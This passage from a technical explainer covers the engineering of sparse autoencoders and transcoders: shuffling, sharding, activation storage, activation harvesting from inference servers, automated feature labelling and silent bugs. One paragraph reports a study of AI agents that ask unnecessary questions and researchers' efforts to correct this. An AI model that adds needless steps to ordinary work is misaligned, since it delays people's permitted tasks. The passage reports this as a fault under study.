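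| Learning rate | 0.00005, falling to zero over the last 20% | Allows finer adjustments near the end |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 activations | Stays below the point where larger batches bring diminishing returns |
| Gradient clipping | Maximum length of 1 | Limits the damage from one unusual batch |

Someone who knows linear algebra could work out the reasons for the first two settings. The other four come from experience training neural networks and seeing which runs become unstable and what usually helps. The SAE's equations don't show that λ should rise over 5% of the run rather than 1% or 20%. The researchers admitted that they had chosen the starting length of the decoder directions "in an unprincipled way" and hadn't tested every decision separately.

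They also needed a way to tell an improvement from chance. They generally adopted a change if it lowered the loss by at least 1% across SAEs of different sizes, or made the method simpler without raising the loss. The number of active features was a less reliable guide. In some cases, training half as many features for twice as long changed the error and the penalty by less than 1% but reduced the number of active features by 30%. At Conerly's urging, the team regularly retrained a standard set of SAEs so that they could compare experiments against it and notice when a change to the code had accidentally made training worse.

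The choice of λ remained a matter of judgement. On the residual stream of a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10 reduced the average number of active features from 82 to 9 but raised the reconstruction error from about 10% to 25%. At λ = 5, the setting used for Sonnet, 33 features were active. *Quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity*, an outside commentary on the Sonnet results, discusses whether Sonnet's much higher count was a problem. It warns against aiming for a particular number out of habit, since the right number may depend on the size of the model.

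The recipe no longer reset dead features during training, because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of the team's runs. The team had tested it on dictionaries of up to several million features. On Sonnet, however, more than a third of the features in the middle-sized dictionary and almost two thirds of those in the largest died. Settings that worked well in small experiments stopped working at a larger size, and scaling laws for the loss did not predict this.

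### Shuffling more data than fits in memory

The recipe assumes that the activations arrive in random order. A language model produces them in the order of the text, and tokens from the same passage tend to share a topic. In the one-layer study, each training step used 8,192 activations. With 250 from each passage, an unshuffled batch would have covered only about 33 passages, and each step would have pulled the dictionary towards the topics of those passages. After a full shuffle, a batch contains on average less than one pair of activations from the same passage. Bricken and colleagues listed taking too many tokens from one passage as one cause of dead features.

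Shuffling a list that fits in a computer's memory is a beginner's exercise. The 10 billion vectors from the one-layer model take up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per number, far more than an ordinary server can hold in memory. Reading them from disk one at a time in random order would be extremely slow, because disks are efficient only when they read long stretches of data.

The usual solution is to shuffle in several passes and divide the work among many machines. With 100 machines and 10 terabytes of data, it could go like this:

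1. Give each machine a hundredth of the data. Each machine reads its share from start to finish and puts every activation into one of 200 groups, choosing the group at random each time.
2. Each group now holds a random sample of the whole dataset and takes up about 50 gigabytes, which fits in memory. Have a machine load one group, shuffle it, and write it back to disk.
3. Read the finished groups one after another during training.

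The result is as random as if a single computer had shuffled the whole dataset at once. For a dataset 100 times as large, the first pass would need 20,000 groups, and each machine would have to write a great many tiny pieces. It is more practical to sort the data into about 150 large groups, then sort each of those into about 150 smaller ones. Each additional pass reads and writes the whole dataset again, so disk speed can also become a limit.

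Anthropic discussed its own system in a June 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the post, describes a distributed shuffle with several passes and concludes that engineering had become the main bottleneck as models grew. The consultancy sells AI services, but the credits in the Sonnet paper also support its conclusion. Jonathan Marcus built a shuffle that could handle larger datasets, with help from Conerly. Conerly and Templeton expanded the collection of activations and sped up data loading during training. Several people built a system to manage interdependent computing jobs.

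### Splitting the SAE across chips

The SAE also became too large for one GPU. Training typically requires storing four numbers for every parameter: its value, its gradient (which shows how to change it), and two running averages used by Adam, the standard training algorithm. At four bytes per number, the largest SAE for the one-layer model needs about 2 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU. The 550-billion-parameter SAE from the earlier example would need 8.8 terabytes, enough to fill 110 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the data passing through it.

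Adly Templeton therefore added tensor parallelism, a form of sharding that divides each matrix among several chips. The simplest way to do this with an SAE is to give each chip a share of the features. Every chip receives the whole activation, calculates the strength of each of its own features, and adds up their directions, weighted by strength, to get a partial reconstruction. The complete reconstruction is a sum over all features, so the chips only need to add their partial results. Each chip can then calculate the error and adjust its own weights.

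The idea is easy to state, but the chips have to exchange data at every step and sit idle if this takes too long. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a forum post about a discussion among Anthropic's researchers, contrasts the simple mathematics of an SAE with the difficulty of building the distributed system to train it. Someone could fully understand the method and still be unable to run it at this size.

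### OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a simpler rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. Only the reconstruction error remains in the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

In the triangle example, with x = (2, 0) and k = 1, the encoder's products are 2, −1 and −1, so TopK keeps the 2 for "code" and discards the others. With the old penalty, a strength of 1.95 gave a slightly lower loss than the correct value of 2. With TopK, 1.95 gives a loss of 0.0025 and 2 gives zero, so training no longer pushes the strengths too low. The researcher also chooses the number of active features directly, without searching for the λ that produces it. But TopK gives every token exactly k features, however simple or complicated the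 token is, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal.

In their experiments on GPT-2 Small, up to 90% of features died if they did nothing to prevent it. They found two remedies. The first was to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as Anthropic also did. The second was an additional loss, which works as follows:

1. Subtract the reconstruction from the activation, which leaves the part that the active features failed to explain.
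2. Among the dead features, pick those with the highest encoder scores, typically 512 of them.
3. Use only these to reconstruct the unexplained part.
4. Add the error of this second attempt, divided by 32, to the main loss.

Dead features normally get no training signal because they don't affect the output. The additional loss gives them one, but requires about 10% more compute. Only 7% of the features in the GPT-4 SAE were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest. This was due more to these remedies than to TopK, since the team's SAEs with a conventional sparsity penalty also had few dead features once the team took other steps to prevent them.

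TopK made it more complicated to divide an SAE among chips, because the strongest features had to be chosen from the whole SAE. Gao and colleagues split their largest SAE into 512 parts. The chips had to share candidate features at every step, so the team limited how many each chip could send. They also used batches of 131,072 tokens, at least 32 times as large as Anthropic's standard batches, so the chips exchanged data less often for the same amount of text. Two common methods of dividing large language models among chips didn't help, because they require a model with many layers.

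Skipping multiplications by zero saved the most computation. Almost all of the 16 million features are inactive on any one token, but standard software multiplies by the zeros anyway. The team wrote their own kernels, small programs that control how a GPU carries out a calculation, to process only the active features. Of the six matrix multiplications in each training step, only the encoder's first one still had to run in full, because all the features must be scored before the strongest can be selected. In theory, this makes training up to six times faster. Gao and colleagues reported that a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

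Other problems appeared only at scale. SAEs for GPT-4 became unstable at high learning rates unless the team clipped the gradients, a step the SAEs for GPT-2 Small hadn't needed. Very occasionally, the additional loss produced an invalid number that could have ruined the run, so the code replaced it with zero. Even OpenAI didn't have enough compute to keep training the SAE with 16 million features until it stopped improving.

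Earlier studies evaluated an SAE by comparing the damage from using its reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% on that measure, but zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE inserted. They found that it would take about 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The features captured much of what GPT-4 does at that layer but missed a great deal.

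OpenAI researchers later used TopK again for an SAE on GPT-4o, with k set to 64. They also trained it further on conversations, according to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). The training data for the Sonnet dictionaries had not included conversations.

Gao and colleagues released their code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and a website where anyone could look through the GPT-4 features. Outsiders could study the results but couldn't repeat the work. A commenter on Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical review of the Sonnet paper, said similarly that independent researchers could carry out some of the tests Casper found missing but couldn't run Anthropic's scaling experiment.

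### Labels written by a language model

In the one-layer study, Adam Jermyn scored 162 features and neurons by hand, without knowing which were which. He looked at text that activated each one weakly as well as strongly, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one in its strongest examples. He gave each one up to 14 points, based on how confident he was in his explanation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the examples and the words the feature made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant he couldn't even form a guess about a typical neuron.

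Nobody could do this for Sonnet, because at one minute per feature, the 12 million living features in the largest dictionary would take about 100 years of full-time work. Bricken and colleagues had already tried automated labelling on the one-layer model, using much the same method as Cunningham and colleagues. Claude 2 wrote each explanation from up to 49 examples of text, then used it to predict activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. The score measured how closely the ranking of the 540 predictions matched that of the real activations. Features again scored well above neurons.

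These scores depend heavily on the choice of examples. Most features are active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. On random text, an explanation can therefore score well by predicting zero almost everywhere, while even a few false positives lower the score sharply. Researchers have to add examples on which the feature is active, but the scores then no longer reflect how the feature behaves on ordinary text.

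A control experiment exposed a more serious weakness. The team scrambled the transformer's weights, destroying everything it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The median automated score was higher than for the real model. Many of the scrambled model's features responded to a single token, such as "file", wherever it appeared, which made them very easy to describe. The real model did better under Jermyn's scoring, partly because that method also included each feature's effect on the output. A high automated score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but the feature may reflect only the text rather than anything the model learned.

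For selected features in Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus read about 1,000 pieces of text that activated a feature and rate how well each matched the proposed description. Ratings ran from 0 for completely irrelevant to 3 for a clean match, and the researchers checked some by hand. Strong activations almost always matched, but weak ones often didn't. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, was slightly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

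*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside review, objects that names like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" give a false sense of security, because the feature usually has nothing to do with the bridge when it is active. Templeton and colleagues had argued that strong activations matter most because they have the greatest effect on the model's behaviour. That argument supports using the name to explain why Sonnet talked about the bridge, but not building a monitor that raises an alert whenever the feature is active, however weakly.

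The rating test also shows only whether the concept is present when the feature is active, not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Gao and colleagues described a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "the word stop" gets a high score because it covers all of those cases. Finding that this description is too broad requires testing it on text where the feature is inactive, which they found extremely expensive with GPT-4. They turned to a cheaper program that describes features as short patterns of words, but it could capture only very simple ones. Templeton and colleagues left the problem for later because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. The tests in Anthropic's later *Interpretability Evals for Dictionary Learning* still relied on how accurately Claude could predict a feature's activations, and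 Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly cautioned that the tests measured only one notion of interpretability.

### What people still had to read

Human work moved to a small number of features and to cases where a label could mislead. In the test of how many concepts the Sonnet dictionaries covered, a language model described the features and a person decided whether each description matched the concept. A feature whose description mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Richard Feynman did not count as a Feynman feature, but one whose description mentioned such physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", just barely did.

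Craig Citro led a closer investigation of a feature that responded to a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. To check whether the feature was specific to Python, the team tried similar errors in C and Scheme, and it responded to those too. It did not respond to misspelled English, so it was not detecting typing errors in general. It also responded to correctly spelled code that divided by zero. "Errors in code" was now the best description, but the only evidence for it was what the feature responded to.

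To test whether Sonnet used the feature, the researchers turned it up while the model read a correct program, and Sonnet predicted an error message. When they turned it down on a faulty program, Sonnet predicted the output the program would have produced without the fault. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the code correctly. The team had ruled out rival explanations one by one, much as Wang and colleagues had with GPT-2 Small. They suspected that Sonnet had many more features for errors in code.

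## Storing and moving activations: Gemma Scope and Kimi K2 Thinking

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 each covered one layer of a model that outsiders couldn't run. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for the open-weight Gemma 2 models. It covered every layer of the 2B and 9B models and a few layers of the 27B model. Each SAE had at most about a million features, far fewer than the largest ones for Sonnet and GPT-4. But there were more than 400 of them, and training each one took billions of activations.

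The Gemma Scope team collected activations by running a model over a large amount of text and saving its activations, a process called activation harvesting. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports saving about 20 pebibytes (PiB) to disk. Google DeepMind's release announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope* (2024), compares this to a million copies of English Wikipedia. The project also used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, or about 15% as much as training Gemma 2 9B.

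### How 20 pebibytes add up

The team collected activations at three sites in every layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer, and the residual stream after both. They trained their mid-sized SAEs on 8 billion tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, the residual stream holds 3,584 numbers for each token, and the team stored each number in four bytes. One site therefore takes up

8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes

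or about 100 tebibytes (TiB), since a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes. The model has 42 layers and so 126 sites. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 78 sites, and its vectors are about two thirds as long, which makes roughly 65 TiB per site. Together the two models need about 17,700 TiB. A pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes, so this agrees with the 17 PiB that Lieberum and colleagues give for both models. The rest of the 20 PiB came from the largest SAEs, which trained on 16 billion tokens, from Gemma 2 27B, and from a reserve of spare tokens.

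Storing each number in two bytes would have halved the total. The team later found that running the finished SAEs and the Gemma models at two bytes per number made a negligible difference. But they did all their training at four bytes, so they didn't test whether an SAE would train equally well on the smaller files.

### Storing the data or running the model again

The team could also have rerun Gemma for each SAE's training data and discarded the activations after use. A language model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, or about 18 billion for Gemma 2 9B. Training an SAE with 131,072 features takes 12 × 131,072 × 3,584 operations per token, or about 5.6 billion. Producing an activation in the last layer takes about three times as much computation as training the SAE on it. For the smallest SAEs, with 16,384 features, it takes about 25 times as much. Activations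 from early layers take less computation because the later layers don't have to run.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once, though the exact numbers depended on the model and the infrastructure. Regenerating would be better for a team with slow disks or too little disk space. It would also suit a team that knew all its settings in advance, since it could run the model once and train every SAE alongside it.

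The Gemma Scope team didn't know all their settings in advance, mainly because of λ, which controls how sparse an SAE is. Their SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature. The penalty counts the active features and ignores their strengths:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

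The team trained several SAEs with different values of λ at each site and released more than 2,000 in total. They wanted to vary λ independently of the other settings and to be able to retrain any SAE at any time. With this many runs, they also needed settings that worked at every site. Activation vector lengths differed between sites by several orders of magnitude, so the team rescaled the vectors to a standard length, which let them use the same learning rate for every run.

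Smaller projects have made the opposite choice. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained the SAEs for all layers of a model at the same time, keeping a million tokens' worth of activations in memory and saving none to disk. Training all of the paper's SAEs took 185 GPU-hours.

Compression is a compromise between the two. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) stored each number in a single byte and then compressed the files. They report that this reduced storage by a factor of up to 3.6, but also that it cut one dataset from about 20 terabytes to about 4, a factor of about five. Rounding to one byte introduced a 12.5% error in the activations before training began. Like the Gemma Scope team, they found that storing activations was faster once a project reused them enough times.

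### Feeding the chips

Saved activations are useful only if the training chips can get them fast enough. The Gemma Scope team trained most of their SAEs on groups of eight TPUs, Google's own AI chips. For an SAE with 131,072 features, the chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. The disks therefore had to deliver

4,096 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ÷ 0.045 seconds ≈ 1.3 billion bytes per second

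which is about 1.2 gibibytes per second. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. If the disks are slower, the chips wait.

Engineers who train language models rarely have this problem. A language model reads each token as an ID of a few bytes, then does a lot of computation on it across many layers. An SAE reads 14,336 bytes for the same token but has only two large matrices, so it finishes each batch quickly and soon needs the next one.

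Training ten SAEs at one site, each with a different λ, would require ten times the disk read speed if each run read the data separately. The team instead built servers that read the data once and shared it among the runs. Each server handled one slice of a site's data and kept several batches in memory. Training runs requested batches from the servers, which continually replaced the oldest batches with new ones.

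The runs went at different speeds because wide SAEs took longer and some runs crashed or had to give up their chips to other jobs. Each run therefore kept a list of the batches it had used, and if it fell behind, the servers went through the data again and supplied what it had missed. As a result, two runs could receive somewhat different data in a different order. This makes comparing two values of λ slightly less clean, because λ is no longer the only difference. Lieberum and colleagues thought the gain in efficiency was well worth this drawback.

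### Splitting the batch or splitting the SAE

The team also had to decide how to divide the work among the eight chips. With data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the SAE and processes an eighth of the batch. The chips then combine their gradients so that the copies stay identical. With tensor parallelism, which Anthropic used in its work on Sonnet, each chip holds a share of the features, and the chips exchange partial reconstructions instead.

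The SAE with 131,072 features has about 940 million parameters, so with data parallelism the chips must combine 940 million gradient values at every step. With tensor parallelism, they exchange the reconstructions for a batch, which contain only 4,096 × 3,584 numbers, or about 15 million. This is about 64 times fewer. For the smallest SAEs, the difference is only a factor of eight.

For small SAEs, the bottleneck is instead moving each batch from the host computer's memory to the chips. With tensor parallelism, each of the eight chips needs the whole batch of 56 mebibytes, while with data parallelism each needs only 7. A large SAE takes long enough to compute that the next batch can arrive in the meantime, but a small one finishes sooner and has to wait. The team therefore used data parallelism for the SAEs with 16,384 features and tensor parallelism for the others. They recommend splitting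 the batch only until the transfer takes slightly less time than the computation.

Applying this rule requires knowing the speed of each connection in the machine and measuring which steps take the most time. The team also needed to estimate storage costs, build servers that could handle crashes, and train networks well. The same people did much of both the engineering and the research. Tom Lieberum, who had worked on the addition network and the Chinchilla study, led work on fast data loading and the training code, with help from Vikrant Varma and Lewis Smith. Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed JumpReLU and led the SAE training. János Kramár, who had redesigned the Chinchilla code for large models, wrote much of the underlying interpretability software, including a library that adapted it to new Gemma models.

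### Gemma Scope 2 and dictionaries that span layers

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a second collection, covering the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first, and trained more than 1 trillion parameters in total.

The new collection includes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. Their size grows much faster than the number of layers. In a model with L layers, a feature in the first layer needs L decoder directions, a feature in the second needs L − 1, and a feature in the last needs one. With the same number of features in every layer, the CLT needs

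L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1) / 2

decoder matrices. Doubling the number of layers makes this almost four times as large.

The CLT that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama-3.2-1B shows how much memory and compute a CLT can need. The model has 16 layers, and the CLT has 65,536 features in each. The vectors contain 2,048 numbers, so each matrix has about 134 million parameters. The 16 encoder matrices and 136 decoder matrices have about 20 billion parameters in total, to explain a model with about 1 billion. Sixteen separate transcoders would need only about 4 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the CLT takes about 330 gigabytes of memory, more than four 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Draye and colleagues divided the features among eight GPUs and trained on 300 million tokens in 17 hours.

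Computation for such models also grows with the square of the number of layers if the software multiplies by every feature. To avoid this, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, adapted sparse kernels, which process only active features, from OpenAI's work on GPT-4. They aimed for about 50 or 150 active features per token in the whole CLT, however many layers the model had. In a model with L layers, each active feature writes to at most L of them, so the decoder's computation grows only in proportion to L.

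The kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, because any feature may become active on the next token. The team therefore split the decoder across many chips. They split the batch as little as possible, since combining gradients for so many parameters would have been very slow.

The choice of activation function affects how easily these two methods work together. With JumpReLU, the number of active features varies from token to token, so the amount of data the chips must exchange can't be known in advance. Early in training, many features are active and ordinary multiplication is faster, so Draye and colleagues' program monitored the number of active features and switched to the sparse method once it was low enough. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a CLT with exactly K active features per token. This lets the chips exchange messages of a fixed size from the start, and the researchers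 found that training steps became 2.9 times faster.

McDougall's team also saved time by building the multi-layer models from SAEs and transcoders that they had already trained on single layers. At first they simply joined these together, but many features in different layers represented nearly the same concept. They then developed this procedure:

1. Start with the earliest layer and select its most important features. (The team had trained the single-layer models so that the first features in each list worked as a small dictionary by themselves.)
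2. For each selected feature, find the features in later layers that respond most strongly to the direction it writes, and cross them off.
3. Move to the next layer and select from the features that remain.
4. Train the combined model, beginning with many active features and lowering the number to the target over 50,000 steps.

The features changed during this training but stayed fairly similar to their starting values, so the single-layer models had provided a good first approximation. Even with these savings, the team trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma models. For the others, they trained crosscoders on four selected layers. A crosscoder is a related kind of SAE that reconstructs several layers together.

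Callum McDougall led most of the project, using a version of the training code that Lieberum and Varma had designed. The second collection needed about five times the storage, but the team built on the existing data system. They kept the original shuffling method and, for the single-layer models, the same division of work among chips. Most of the new problems came from the multi-layer models.

### A harvest from a trillion-parameter model

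Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire saved the activations of one layer of the model for 3 billion tokens and trained an SAE on them. The dataset was small compared with Gemma Scope's, and the difficulty was getting the activations out of the model at a reasonable speed.

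At 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as an example of a simple approach, 3 billion tokens would take 347 days. Goodfire therefore used SGLang, an open-source inference server. This is a program for running large models efficiently for many users at once. With some changes to SGLang, Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on each node of eight GPUs while saving the activations. On ten nodes, this gives

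3,000,000,000 ÷ (14,000 × 10) ≈ 21,400 seconds

or just under six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same machines would have taken closer to a week. The better software therefore saved about 13,000 GPU-hours, and the run itself used about 480.

Goodfire reports storing about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token, which is also plausible. Kimi's residual stream has 7,168 numbers per token. At two bytes each, a common precision for running large models, 3 billion tokens fill 43 terabytes before compression. Each node produced about 200 megabytes of uncompressed data per second, which a good solid-state drive can handle. Saving all 61 layers would have required about 12 gigabytes per second from each node.

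### Why ordinary hooks fail

A researcher usually saves activations from a small model by attaching a hook, a short function that runs whenever data passes through a chosen part of the network. The data arrives in a block with one row for each document and one column for each token, an arrangement that inference servers don't keep.

SGLang collects requests as they come in and joins their tokens end to end, so that the GPUs always have enough to do. This is called continuous batching. It also cuts long documents into pieces and processes them in separate passes, which is called chunked prefill. Suppose that a server can handle eight tokens per pass and receives document A with five tokens, B with six and C with three:

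| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 | Row 6 | Row 7 | Row 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| Second pass | B4 | B5 | B6 | C1 | C2 | C3 | | |

A hook receives the vectors without these labels. The first row of the second pass belongs to the fourth token of B, but a program that restarts its count with each pass would record it as the first token of a new document.

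Tensor parallelism causes a different problem, which Goodfire faced because it had to divide Kimi among eight GPUs. At many points in the computation, each GPU has only a partial result. A hook on every GPU would save eight fragments that have to be combined correctly, or eight identical copies if it ran after the GPUs had exchanged their results. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) calls common tools such as the logit lens "fundamentally incompatible" with this way of running a model. Goodfire avoided the problem by saving activations just after an MLP layer, where the GPUs have already combined their results, so it needed only one copy.

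Servers also use CUDA graphs, which are recordings of a sequence of GPU operations. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain in *OrigaMI* that the GPU can replay such a recording without involving the CPU. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so it doesn't run during the replay. Goodfire did not use CUDA graphs. They are most useful when a model generates text one token at a time, and Goodfire had prepared all its text beforehand. Kimi only had to process this text, which is much faster than generating it because the GPUs can process many tokens of a document together.

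The study of Mary and John in GPT-2 Small relied on how strongly each head attended to each name. Fast modern servers calculate attention in small blocks and discard the attention scores immediately, without writing them to the GPU's main memory. Blum and colleagues had to write a new GPU kernel to recover them.

### Copying without stopping the model

The simplest way to save an activation is to stop the model, copy the vector to the CPU, and continue. Doing this for every batch would leave the GPUs idle much of the time. Goodfire let the model continue while other parts of the program did the copying:

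1. When a batch of activations is ready, the GPU copies it to a reserved area of its own memory. This is very fast, and the model can carry on immediately.
2. The program adds a small record to a queue. The record contains the location of the copy, information about the tokens, and a signal that the GPU sets when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread on the CPU waits for the signal and then moves the activations to a part of the computer's memory that the GPU can transfer to directly.
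4. Another thread separates the batch into documents, labels each vector, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

The signal in step 2 matters because the program reuses the same memory. If the CPU thread started too early, it could read vectors from an earlier batch. These would be normal activations, but for different tokens.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of design helps in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. They saved activations from seven places in every layer of three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34 to 60% overhead, and NNsight, a popular interpretability library, added 54 to 71%. Their own system, which also uses a queue and copies activations in the background, added 0.4 to 6.8% and took about 11,000 lines of code to build.

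The speed of the connection between GPU and CPU limits every design. When Yu and colleagues tried to save everything, including attention patterns, while a model processed text at full speed, the overhead rose to between 575% and 726%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown, so researchers still have to choose which activations to save.

### Keeping track of the tokens

In step 4, Goodfire's program had to undo SGLang's rearranging. For each vector, it recorded the document, the position within the document, and the piece that the vector came from. This was difficult because the labels inside SGLang change meaning. For example, a field for sequence lengths refers to one thing while the model is processing input and another while it is generating output.

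This work was mostly software engineering and involved very little neural network theory. Goodfire needed people who could understand a large program written by others and change only a small part of it. They had to know how GPUs and CPUs share memory and how to write threads that don't interfere with each other. They also needed to know enough about transformers to choose a place where the activations were complete, and enough about SAEs to realise that they could skip text generation.

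Public tools have begun to cover some of this. *vLLM Hook v1* (November 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, another widely used inference server. The user lists in a configuration file which internal states to save, and the plug-in works with CUDA graphs. When Yu and colleagues tested a plug-in of the same name a few months earlier, it made the first token take 10 to 15 times as long to arrive, even at one request per second.

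### Errors that don't cause a crash

If an off-by-one error in Goodfire's program had given every vector the label of the next token, the loss, the number of dead features and the reconstruction error would all have been the same, because an SAE trains only on the vectors, not their labels.

The mistake would have misled people about what the features represent. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a feature for first names would seem to respond to "and", "went" and "gave". A language model might describe it as "the word after a person's name", which is plausible because GPT-2 Small has heads that copy information about "John" to the next word. The description could also get a high automated score, because the test text would have the same wrong labels. Turning the feature up might reveal the error, if the model began to produce names.

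Shuffling errors are harder to notice because they change the results only slightly. In *Same model, better performance*, Greco and Rawlik (2025) found one in BEND, a benchmark for language models trained on DNA. Much like SAE training, BEND runs a model once, saves its internal vectors, and trains a small network on them. It stored the vectors in genome order, where neighbouring samples often overlap. For one task, it shuffled only 200 of almost a million samples at a time.

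Greco and Rawlik shuffled the samples before storing them and ran the task again. The task was to predict a chemical change to DNA, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Model | Original order | Shuffled before storage |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 0.868 | 0.900 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
| ResNet-LM | 0.890 | 0.919 |

DNABERT-2 ranked first with the samples in their original order, but ResNet-LM ranked first after proper shuffling. Nothing in the original results looked wrong. The scores also depended on how much computer memory a researcher had, since more memory let the program mix more samples at once.

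It isn't clear how much shuffling matters for SAEs. Anthropic had shuffled its whole dataset, but for Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle wouldn't have made a significant difference, but they hadn't checked systematically. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, used a method that can't shuffle tokens at all. He compared batches of 2 passages with batches of 32 and found only minor differences. However, he was fine-tuning SAEs that were already trained, so the result may not apply to training from scratch.

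An inference server can also have errors of its own, which carry over into the activations collected from it. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. About 31% came from the server's own logic, 26% from its implementation of a particular model, 25% from GPU kernels, and 19% from rounding. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) describes cases where information from one document leaked into another because the program hadn't separated them properly. In the earlier example, the activations for C would contain traces of B.

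A more ordinary problem is padding, the meaningless tokens that many programs add to short documents to make them all the same length. The model is supposed to ignore these tokens, but *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) reports that a widely used library treats them as real text if the user leaves out one setting. The paper also found that even a handful of them could shift a model's activations. The Gemma Scope team left padding tokens out of their data, but this alone wouldn't protect the activations on the real text if the model had attended to the padding.

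Dividing the SAE among chips can introduce more errors. If the chips fail to exchange their partial results at some step, each continues with an incomplete result, and training may still appear to progress. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool for finding such errors. The tool detected all 11 known silent bugs reproduced from two of Nvidia's training libraries and found three new ones in the latest versions.

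Sometimes an error supports the conclusion researchers hope for. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied AI agents that ask unnecessary questions and tried to correct this by editing the models. They found five bugs in their own testing software and concluded that two would have produced a false result. In one case, the software didn't stop reading at the end of a model's answer, so "d1" became "d1user" and was marked wrong. This made the unedited model look worse than it was, so every edited model looked better by comparison. They noticed because they checked whether the unedited model behaved the same way in the final tests as it had during data collection.

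A researcher can check harvested activations in a similar way, by running a few documents one at a time through a simple, slow version of the model and comparing the vectors at known positions with the stored ones. The two sets won't always match exactly. Yu and colleagues found that saving activations at certain points inside an attention layer slightly changed the model's output, because it forced the GPU to round numbers it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. The researcher has to judge whether a small difference comes from rounding or a mistake.

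## Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet couldn't show how features in different layers work together. On March 27, 2025, Anthropic published two papers about tracing these interactions through a whole model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the model's answer.

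### Replacing the MLP layers

MLP layers make SAEs awkward for this purpose. Suppose researchers train one SAE on an MLP layer's inputs and another on its outputs. An input feature affects an output feature through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the size of the effect depends on which other features are active.

A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP layer. It is trained to predict the layer's output from its input, using a wide hidden layer in which only a few features are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this way of tracing circuits through MLP layers.

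Ameisen's team used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the type that Google DeepMind later trained for Gemma 3. For layer ℓ, a CLT computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

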